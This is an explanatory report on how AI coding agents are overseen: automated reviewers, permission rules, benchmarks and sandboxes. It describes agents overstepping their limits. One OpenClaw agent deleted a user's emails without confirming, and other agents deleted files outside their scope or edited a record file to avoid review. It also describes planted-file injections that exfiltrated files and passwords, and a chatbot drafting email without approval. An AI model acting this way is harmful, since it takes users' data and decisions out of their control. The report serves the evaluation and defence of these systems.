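The second stage may be worthwhile because it removes most false blocks, although it lets more of the dangerous actions through. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 actions are overeager, the same 1-in-500 rate as in the earlier example. The first stage alone would catch about 19 of them and wrongly block about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would catch about 17 and wrongly block 40. Adding the second stage would prevent about 800 false blocks but miss about two more overeager actions. Even with both stages, about 70 percent of all blocks would be mistaken, because harmless actions are so much more common.

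The 17 percent miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project's code), and the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the project's stored history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

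### After a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. After a false block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user starts getting prompts again. If she approves the action, auto mode resumes. If nobody is there to answer, as in an overnight job, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

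These prompts are rare and appear only after the agent has run into repeated trouble. Both features made browser warnings more effective, so people may read these prompts more carefully than ordinary permission prompts, though Anthropic gives no figures on how users respond.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This reduces interruptions but leaves the reviewer with less information. If the agent had asked Dana whose files to include, the reviewer would have read her answer.

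### How Codex and Cursor differ

Codex and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, also have automated reviewers. The table draws on OpenAI's description of the Codex reviewer and on Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Most reading, and edits in the working folder | Whatever the sandbox allows | Actions on an approved list, and commands that can run in the sandbox |
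| What the reviewer can learn from | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Also tool results and the agent's visible messages, with read-only checks if needed | It can open and search files on the user's computer |
| After blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | The agent can put a blocked action to the user |

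Codex and Cursor give the reviewer more information, which also exposes it to text that an attacker may have planted. Unlike Claude Code's reviewer, Cursor's can open a script before letting the agent run it. Cursor also has a separate protection that stops the agent from deleting files automatically, so Dana might still get a prompt for the action that matters most.

The Codex reviewer checks only the few actions that would go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer route after four denials and stopped to ask after the other three, so the user got three questions instead of 720. In a separate test, the reviewer stopped 90.3 percent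 of invented overeager actions.

Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, according to Gomes and McPeak in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. About 7 percent of conversations that use the reviewer are interrupted at least once. During testing, Gomes and McPeak also looked for actions that the reviewer allowed on some runs and blocked on others. They took this inconsistency as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

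### What flagged sessions can show

The best evidence that auto mode prevents harm in real work is still Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, and Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested. The sessions came only from accounts that allow Anthropic to analyze their data.

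The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often either mode leads to harm. Suppose equal numbers of people use the two modes, and the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. At the reported rates, each group would contain 63 harmful sessions, and the two modes would be equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Auto mode sessions may be flagged more often for minor matters because they tend to run longer, but a longer session also gives the agent more chances to do serious harm, so the comparison could be biased in favor of either mode.

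"Manual approval" can also include actions that nobody approved, because a broad allow rule lets commands run without a prompt in manual mode. Auto mode ignores such rules, so part of the gap may come from fewer unchecked commands in auto mode rather than from a reviewer that judges better than people do.

Anthropic also commissioned the safety company Apollo Research to attack its products. Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more context about the projects it was protecting, the reviewer's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Some of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it didn't come only from learning the examples.

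In a prompt injection test by another company, Trajectory Labs, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 attempts, and none succeeded. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average without a reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The test is better evidence for the reviewer in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with automated review.

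### Ordinary commands on the wrong objects

The evidence against relying on automated reviewers comes from requests with a clear aim and unclear limits, such as Dana's. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 such requests, written for a benchmark called AmPermBench. Each request was to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or project branches. The requests varied in how precisely the user named the targets, how many objects were at stake and how serious a mistake would be. An answer key listed the objects the agent could properly change.

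On these tasks in April 2026, the agent in Claude Code's auto mode took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81 percent of those it should have stopped. The reviewer did not assess 93 of the 253 actions because the agent made them by editing files in the project. When the agent couldn't find the proper command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that recorded them instead. This had the same effect, but auto mode treated it as a routine edit. Ji and colleagues used stand-ins for the real command-line tools, so agents may do this less often in ordinary work.

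Edits exempt from review explain only part of the result. Among the 160 actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3 percent of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate ones. It tended to question commands that affected many objects at once, but rarely questioned a command that deleted one branch belonging to somebody else. If it treated Dana's agent the same way, it would be more likely to question archiving 4,000 files than deleting the single file a colleague needs.

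This study tested one product with one agent model. In November 2026, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reported results on the same 128 tasks for newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and for a third coding agent, Qwen Code.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Out-of-scope actions blocked | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
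| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 46% | 37% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 20% | 31% |

A reviewer that could tell out-of-scope actions from authorized ones would block a much larger share of the out-of-scope ones. In this test, the reviewers in Codex and Qwen Code blocked a smaller share of out-of-scope actions than of authorized ones, and none of the three differences was statistically significant. The table doesn't rank the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions. The decisions also varied from run to run. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

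The researchers then replaced the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company. This didn't reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the program treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Giving the reviewer more information about the objects didn't reduce misses either. Across nine models given the same test, the miss rate was 58 percent with the usual information, 62 percent with tool results added, and 59 percent when the reviewer also saw each object's owner and status. False blocks fell from 25 to 16 percent.

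### Limits that nobody had stated

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the limit the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete outdated files linked to a range of ticket numbers. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files. The request didn't mention ownership, so even a reviewer that knew a file belonged to somebody else had no instruction to leave it alone.

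The researchers therefore added one statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to the login component. They then had each product's reviewer judge the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
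| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which stricter instructions alone would probably not achieve. Stating the scope also made tool results useful. In the common test, doing so reduced the miss rate to 9 percent, and adding tool results reduced it to 2 percent. When the agent cancels a job by number, an earlier listing may be the only record of whose job it is. Withholding tool results protects Claude Code's reviewer from planted text, but it can also hide a fact needed to decide whether an action is in scope.

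Some misses remained for a different reason. Codex rates separately how well the request authorizes an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 medium-risk actions as having little authorization and still approved 16 of them. For nearly all of these, it wrote that the damage would be small or reversible. A user who has forbidden something probably expects the agent to obey even when disobeying would do little damage.

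Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When all three repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 percent for Codex. For Qwen Code it rose only from 21 to 49 percent, partly because Qwen Code kept trying to write to a memory file and being refused.

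These figures are the best that stated limits could achieve. The researchers took the statements from the answer key, so each contained exactly the limits that decided whether an action was right. Dana would have to write hers without an answer key, and she might remember to protect payroll but forget the measurements. The study didn't test incomplete or mistaken statements.

### How 89 percent caught fits with 54 to 93 percent missed

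In the experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, the reviewer blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands. Automated reviewers missed most out-of-scope actions in the studies from April and November.

The results are compatible because the tests used different actions. Anthropic's testers and reviewer saw commands that were clearly dangerous whoever gave them. AmPermBench used ordinary commands on objects that the user hadn't agreed to include. Compare two actions that Dana's agent might propose:

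`rm -rf /srv/shared`

`mv /srv/shared/trial/readings.csv /srv/archive/`

The first command deletes the entire shared folder, and a reviewer can see the danger by reading it. The second looks like exactly what Dana asked for. It is out of scope only if a colleague is still using the readings, and neither the command nor her request shows whether anyone is.

A reviewer could avoid such misses by blocking every action on an object the user hadn't named. But Dana named no files, so the agent couldn't do anything until she answered a question. A reviewer can check whether the agent's actions stay within what she agreed to in writing, but it can't consent for her.

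### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Sometimes the missing fact is what the command will do, and a program can find that out without asking anyone. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but it does whatever the project's own files define, which may include deleting the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs each command before the reviewer decides on it:

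1. Caper saves a snapshot of the isolated environment in which the agent works, with the network switched off.
2. It runs the command there and records what happens, but doesn't yet show the agent the result.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output, and any passwords or keys the command read.
4. A model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

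The researchers tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of coding requests that can lead to harm, and on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each of the 102 with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the harmless version was always a mistake.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden effects | Harmless twins blocked |
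|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the reviewer in the auto mode row, so that row doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. But Caper used the same model, so comparing the second and third rows is a fair test of what the report of effects adds.

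The report mattered most for avoiding false blocks. Without it, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins because it couldn't tell them from the dangerous versions. When a model predicted the effects from the files instead, harm fell to 3.9 percent, but the reviewer still blocked the same share of the twins. A weaker reviewer that saw the real effects blocked far fewer twins but allowed slightly more harm than before, so the reviewer's judgment still matters even when it has good evidence.

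On SABER, Caper blocked almost a quarter of all commands, and the share of tasks the agent safely completed fell from 57.4 percent without a reviewer to 48.6 percent with it. Caper added only about half a second to each command it allowed, on top of the reviewer's own decision time.

A trial run also can't cover everything an agent does. Caper can undo changes to files in its own environment, but it can't undo an email or a change on another server, so it switches off the network. A malicious script might detect the trial and do nothing harmful until later. Caper's reviewer also reads tool results, which Claude Code withholds because they could contain planted text, and neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to the system.

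For Dana's `find` command, a trial run on a copy of the folder would show that it deletes 4,000 files, including a colleague's measurements, but not whether the colleague still needs them. In the study of stated scope, details about the objects reduced misses only once the reviewer knew the limits. The trial run's report might therefore be more useful to Dana than to a second model, because she can recognize her colleague's work or ask about it. With 4,000 deletions, though, Caper would have to summarize the list to stay within its eight-kilobyte limit, and the summary might not name the one file that matters.

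## Rules the user sets in advance

A trial run can show Dana what a command does, but someone still has to decide whether the agent may run it. She can make many of those decisions before the agent starts. A permission rule works the same way on the five-hundredth action as on the first, however tired she is, and unlike automated review, it doesn't depend on a guess about what she meant.

Dana can write rules beforehand, while she has time to think about what the folder contains. She can also save one from a prompt by choosing "always allow" or "don't ask again" while the agent waits. Both kinds of rule can end up in the same file, because Claude Code saves approved shell commands in the project's local settings file, which Anthropic also recommends for personal settings. If Dana opens that file months later, a rule she considered carefully will look just like one she saved in a hurry. Approvals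 for editing files don't accumulate, because they end with the session.

### How one approval becomes a broad rule

When a user presses "don't ask again", the program saves some or all of the command as a rule. A rule with the exact text will seldom match again, because agents rarely write the same command twice, but a rule with only the first word covers far more than the user saw. In an example from a developer's blog post, *Claude Code (Part 4)*, choosing "don't ask again" for a command in PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language, made Claude Code save the rule `Bash(pwsh:*)`, which allows every PowerShell command in that project.

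The coding agent OpenCode stores somewhat more of the command. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries, generated by a language model, to decide how many words to keep. For `git`, which tracks versions of code, it keeps two words. A user who permanently allows one `git commit` therefore allows all commits, but not `git push`, which sends the code to a server.

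Keeping more words doesn't help much when the command starts a program that can run any code it receives. Suppose Dana's agent asks to run a short Python script that counts old files, and she allows all Python commands from then on. The rule `Bash(python:*)` would also match this command:

`python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/srv/shared')"`

The Python command deletes the entire shared folder. Dana's rule about asking before `rm` doesn't apply, because the command begins with `python`. Allowing every Python command lets the agent do nearly anything Dana's own account can do.

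Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing shell commands. That share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Anthropic also reports that 5 percent allowed every shell command and another 43 percent allowed any program in a scripting language such as Python. The wording suggests that these are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who had written a rule had effectively allowed everything. If they are shares of only the users who had written a rule, about half had done so.

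The broad rules that auto mode ignores apply again as soon as the user leaves that mode. Anthropic's list of rules to ignore also includes rules for commands that run a project's stored scripts, and the company acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

Even a careful set of rules can work differently in another product. Claude Code checks deny rules first, while OpenCode applies the last rule that matches. If Dana denied access to the payroll folder, and a later rule allowed access to the whole shared folder containing it, Claude Code would still block access to payroll, but OpenCode would allow it.

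### What people do with rules of their own

Users might choose better rules if the choices were in plain language. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. In August 2026, the participants supervised an imaginary assistant through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. Those tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride, while the other seven were out of scope, such as adding travel insurance or reading private messages.

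Each participant used one of three designs:

- **Approving each action.** The participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** A model allowed eight actions automatically and left the other ten, including all seven out-of-scope ones, to the participant.
- **User-written rules.** The participant first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions, such as searching the inbox, belonged to none of these and ran automatically.

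| | Approving each action | Model review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-scope actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the order of the actions and differences between them, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approving each action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap between user-written rules and model review was less certain and lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

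Most of the rules left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "automatically". The 35 people in this group faced 245 out-of-scope actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "automatically" rules let 15 run. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of those (67 percent). If they had refused prompts as often as the people who were asked to approve every action, this design would have blocked about 61 percent of out-of-scope actions, slightly more than asking about every action did.

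The experiment doesn't show why they approved so many. Selection may be one reason, because people who chose "never" for private information didn't get a prompt about it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. But selection can't explain the overall gap, which includes all seven actions for everyone. People who had chosen "ask me first" may also have felt they had already been careful and taken the prompt as a sign that the assistant was behaving properly, though this is only a guess.

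"Ask" was often a reasonable choice because one rule had to cover different actions, such as deleting a duplicate itinerary, which was part of the task, and permanently deleting an old timesheet, which was not. The "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions along with the unwanted ones. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two examples of each kind of action. When they wanted the two treated differently, they usually chose "ask" for the whole category.

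Participants often approved out-of-scope actions that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. An "ask" rule sent them such an action for a decision in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. Even so, people in all three groups reported feeling in control.

The study was a simulation in which nobody could lose money or files, and the groups were small. Yan assigned participants at random only at first, then recruited more people for the user-written rules alone. Among the 94 people from the random phase, the gap between user-written rules and approving each action was 25 points, so the later recruits didn't create it, but only 16 of the 94 had written rules. The four broad categories may also have pushed people towards "ask", and narrower ones might have led to firmer decisions.

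### Why people blocked 60 percent here and 14 percent elsewhere

People asked to approve each action in Yan's study blocked about 60 percent of out-of-scope actions, while testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Several differences between the studies may have contributed to this gap.

Fatigue probably explains little of the gap. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session.

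The prompts were also easier to understand than shell commands, since "Read your private messages" requires no technical knowledge. But players of the browser game, who knew to look for threats, refused most of the obviously destructive commands, so technical wording alone doesn't stop people from recognizing a danger when they are looking for one.

Yan's participants had good reason to expect unwanted actions. Their only job was to supervise the assistant, and they spent about eight seconds on each action, whereas the testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. More than a third of the assistant's actions were out of scope, while each tester's session contained one planted command. Before starting, Yan's participants had answered eight questions about what an assistant should do. Five of the questions described an assistant acting without being asked, including posting publicly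 and reading private messages, so participants had a strong hint about what to watch for.

Expectation is therefore most likely the main explanation, though the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it. They also measured different things, because an out-of-scope action may be harmless or even welcome. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, 30 of the 34 people who had to approve each action allowed it. Excluding that call, they blocked 68 percent of out-of-scope actions.

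Dana is more like one of the testers. She gave the agent the task so that she could do something else, and the approval prompts she sees show commands, few of which are harmful. If she had to approve each action, 60 percent would be an optimistic estimate of the share of out-of-scope actions she would catch.

### Approvals that hold only within limits

A saved approval would be safer if it covered more than one action but less than everything a tool can do. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system for granting approvals of this kind. It works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools such as email and file storage. With this protocol, "always allow" usually covers every use of a tool, whatever arguments the agent gives it. If a user permanently allows a file search in a sales folder, the agent can later use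 the same tool to search her entire home folder without asking her.

ConLeash describes each tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does. It then arranges the possible values from narrower to wider:

| What ConLeash checks | How it orders the limits |
|---|---|
| Source and destination | A file is narrower than its folder, and the folder is narrower than the whole computer; an internal network is narrower than the internet |
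| Sensitivity | Ordinary data alone is narrower than ordinary and sensitive data together |
| Effects | Reading alone is narrower than reading and writing, and so on for deleting and running programs |

Write a new call as (*s*, *d*, *t*, *E*), for its source, destination, sensitivity and effects, and an earlier approval as (*s*′, *d*′, *t*′, *E*′). If ⊑ means "is no wider than", the approval covers the call when

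*s* ⊑ *s*′, *d* ⊑ *d*′, *t* ⊑ *t*′ and *E* ⊑ *E*′

All four conditions must hold. Suppose Dana lets her agent read any file in `/srv/shared/trial`. It can then read another ordinary file there without a prompt. If it tries to delete that file, ConLeash prompts her because deletion goes beyond the approved effects. ConLeash also prompts her if the agent tries to read the payroll folder, which is outside the approved source.

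When ConLeash needs approval, it lets the user choose how much to approve, such as this file, this folder, or everything below the parent folder. Her choice becomes a rule for later calls. Unlike Wu and colleagues' predictor, ConLeash doesn't predict what the user would say outside the limits she has approved. If several stored decisions cover a call, ConLeash applies the most specific one, and it asks the user if equally specific ones conflict.

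Users can also type limits in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside `/project/` to external recipients", and no later approval overrides them. ConLeash tracks sensitive data as the agent uses it, so an agent that compressed a sensitive file still could not email the result in violation of such a limit.

Sixteen people each completed three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts offering "allow", "deny" and "always allow". They chose a standing approval in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3 percent with ordinary prompts. Earlier approvals covered 41.9 percent of the tool calls under ConLeash, so those calls needed no new prompt. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

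Participants then typed their own limits for three more tasks. ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 limits. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to interpret.

The study suggests that people will make standing decisions if they can see how much each one covers. In Yan's experiment, a rule about deletion covered every deletion, which may be why so few people made standing decisions. But ConLeash still leaves the decision to the user when a call crosses a limit, and Yan's participants approved two thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about.

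Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and judged that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had already approved. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. In one session, an agent working in one project's folder deleted another project's folder. The comparison favors ConLeash, however, because they identified the 291 calls using their own system's definition of a limit. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions, not for actions beyond earlier approvals, and the users might have welcomed many of the 291.

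In ConLeash, a language model has to describe each call before the fixed rules can check it. This took 4.7 seconds per call, and a wrong description can make the program apply the wrong rule. ConLeash also can't express time limits such as "allow this today".

### When a rule fits one case and fails the next

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with email. Someone emails a user's agent asking for the details of a family reunion. The sender may not be a relative, and perhaps only the user can tell. If her approval for a cousin becomes a rule for anyone who asks about the reunion, the agent will share the details with a stranger too.

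Janus is a test bench for comparing ways to involve users in permission decisions. Brigham and colleagues used it to test six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. Asking users improved privacy and security, and help from AI could make their decisions less demanding, but no design performed best across all the tests. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan cites its results as evidence that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Because the users were simulated, the tests can show how a rule fails but not how often real people would encounter that failure.

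Of the 21 systems Michael and Roesner surveyed, two update their rules by generalizing from a user's single decisions but offer no way to prevent or reverse the update.

A program could wait for several similar answers before proposing a rule. Yan suggests that if a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the program might offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may only reflect fatigue. Yan's proposal is safer than generalizing without telling the user, because the rule is narrow and the user has to confirm it. But a user who approved ten messages without reading them may also confirm the rule without reading it. A program could reduce that risk by showing what the proposed rule would have allowed over the past month.

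Users also need to be able to undo a rule that turns out to be wrong. Permissions in AC4A can overlap, and Sharma and Grossman note that removing one therefore doesn't necessarily remove the access. If Dana lets the agent read the trial folder and later the whole shared folder, withdrawing the first permission doesn't stop the agent from reading the trial folder. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in mid-2026, they found no way within the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

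An "ask" setting may not always trigger an approval prompt, either. In the same tests, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without one, although the tool was set to "Needs approval". When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request.

Rules are easiest to set in advance when the user wants no exceptions. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave agents blanket approval but kept certain commands, passwords or sensitive code off-limits. Dana could permanently block the agent from the payroll folder, because it is unlikely to need that folder for this task or the next one. She can't write such a rule for "files somebody still needs", since she doesn't know which files those are.

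Even a strict ban works only if the program can detect every way of breaking it. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study, includes a settings file for Claude Code meant to let the agent work without permission prompts but keep it off the web. The file blocks the agent's web tools and the download programs `curl` and `wget` by name, and allows every other shell command. A Python script can open a web page without using any of the blocked tools, so the file also turns on the sandbox, whose restrictions don't depend on the command's name.

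## Sandboxes, and settings the agent cannot change

A sandbox works regardless of how a command is worded because it acts while the program is running. A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, and the operating system blocks anything outside the sandbox's limits. If Dana's agent may write only to `/srv/shared/trial`, `rm`, `find` and a Python script will all fail to delete anything in the payroll folder.

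Codex uses sandboxing tools built for the operating system, such as Seatbelt on a Mac and Bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox's limits also cover every program that a command starts, so the agent can't escape them by having one program launch another.

### What runs inside Codex's sandbox

In its usual setting for local work, Codex lets the agent write inside the workspace, which is the folder where the user started it plus temporary folders such as `/tmp`. The network is off. Suppose Dana starts Codex in `/srv/shared` with this setting, and the group's archive is in `/srv/archive`. Going by OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, her agent's actions would turn out as follows:

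| What the agent tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read files in the shared folder | It goes ahead |
| Delete files in the shared folder | It goes ahead |
| Move files to `/srv/archive` | Codex asks, because the archive is outside the workspace |
| Contact a web server | Codex asks |
| Use a connected app's tool that is labelled destructive | Codex asks |
| Change the project's Codex settings, in the folder `.codex` | The sandbox refuses |

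The agent could therefore delete 4,000 files without asking but would have to ask before archiving one. A sandbox limits where the agent can act, regardless of whether anyone can undo the action.

Dana can remove the unnecessary question by adding the archive to the folders where the agent may write. Getting the agent to ask the missing question is harder. OpenAI recommends letting the agent edit freely only in folders under version control and giving it read-only access everywhere else. With read-only access, the agent would ask Dana about every change.

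Claude Cowork has an intermediate setting that lets the agent write to a folder but not delete from it. With that setting, the agent could copy the old files to the archive and leave the originals for Dana to delete after checking the copies.

With approval prompts off, the agent in Codex does what it can within the sandbox, which suits an overnight job. If prompts are on and Dana approves a request to go beyond the sandbox, the command runs outside it. A script that she approves because it needs the network may then also be able to change any file her account can change.

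### How many questions a sandbox removes

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use of Claude Code. This figure measures convenience, not safety, since turning off every prompt would reduce them by 100 percent. Anthropic didn't report how many harmful actions occurred with and without the sandbox.

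The case for safety depends on the limits that replaced the prompts. Anthropic argues that these limits must cover both files and the network. An agent that could reach any server could send out the user's passwords, and one that could write to any file could change the system to give itself network access.

The remaining prompts concern steps outside the sandbox, so they should be more informative than the average prompt was before, but they may still not be very informative. Trębacz and colleagues describe many of the actions that leave Codex's sandbox as mundane network calls or simple Python scripts.

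The advantage of a sandbox over any reviewer, human or automated, is that it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the danger. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included instructions for Claude Code to read a file of passwords and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

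The user had supplied the instructions, so a reviewer comparing the action with the user's request would have found that the two matched. A sandbox that hid the password file or blocked the outside server would have stopped the transfer anyway. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so they don't show how often such tricks work in general.

### What a sandbox can't judge

A sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of the access it permits. In another case Anthropic describes, Claude Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a planted file could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed and allowed the upload, because the files went to an approved address.

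Anthropic now assumes that approving an address allows everything that anyone can do there. It fixed this case with a program that lets requests through only if they carry the session's own key. That works because a computer can compare two keys, but it can't check in the same way whether Dana would have wanted her agent to send a particular email from her account.

Some of an agent's actions run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own file-editing tools or its connections to outside services. If Dana connects her mailbox through one of those services, the sandbox on her computer does not protect her mail.

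A file the agent writes inside the sandbox can also do harm later. Zed's *Sandboxing*, documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the example of an agent that adds a malicious command to a project's build instructions. The command runs only when the user builds the project in an ordinary terminal, which has no sandbox.

Finally, a command may run outside the sandbox. If Bubblewrap is missing or can't start, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and add a warning to the output. By default, Claude Code lets a command that failed in the sandbox run again outside it, and an allow rule can approve that second attempt without a prompt. Claude Code also has a strict mode that prevents the second attempt.

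### Making a mistake cheap

Version control and backups can make an agent's mistakes easy to repair, but don't prevent them. If an agent ruins a file under version control, the user can restore the last recorded version and lose only the changes made since.

The stored history has to be safe from the agent too. Codex makes the folder that holds it read-only, so a command in the sandbox can't erase old versions. This also stops the agent from recording a new version unless it leaves the sandbox. Zed is stricter, because no approval makes that folder writable while the sandbox is on.

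For Dana's files, the equivalent is a backup. In the earlier example, one deletion in 500 was a costly mistake, so deleting a file had an expected loss of $10, compared with $2 for leaving it. If someone can restore a deleted file from a backup with an hour's work, worth $50, the expected loss from deleting falls to 10 cents, or about 60 cents if one restoration in 20 fails. Even at 60 cents, asking Dana first would save only about 10 cents if it caught 17 percent of the mistakes, and interrupting her costs 50 cents. The agent should therefore delete the file without asking.

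The calculation assumes somebody notices the loss in time, but people are least likely to notice when old files disappear. If the group's backups go back 90 days and a colleague looks for her measurements after a year, the backups will no longer contain them. An archive without an expiry date is safer for this task, although it takes up space somewhere else. The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach, or a planted instruction could make the agent delete both copies.

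Neither method helps with disclosure. Once the agent has emailed the payroll file to a stranger, restoring the original changes nothing.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It deleted hundreds of her messages without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on (Ahmed, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, 2026).

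Yue had reason to trust the agent. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. But her real inbox was much larger. When the program condenses a long conversation, a step called compaction, it can lose an instruction. Ahmed mentions these "compaction effects" and writes that Yue called her error a "rookie mistake".

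OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says the agent ignored a critical safety rule. But the rule was only an instruction the director gave in the conversation, and no program enforced it. The test inbox couldn't reveal this weakness if it was too small to trigger compaction.

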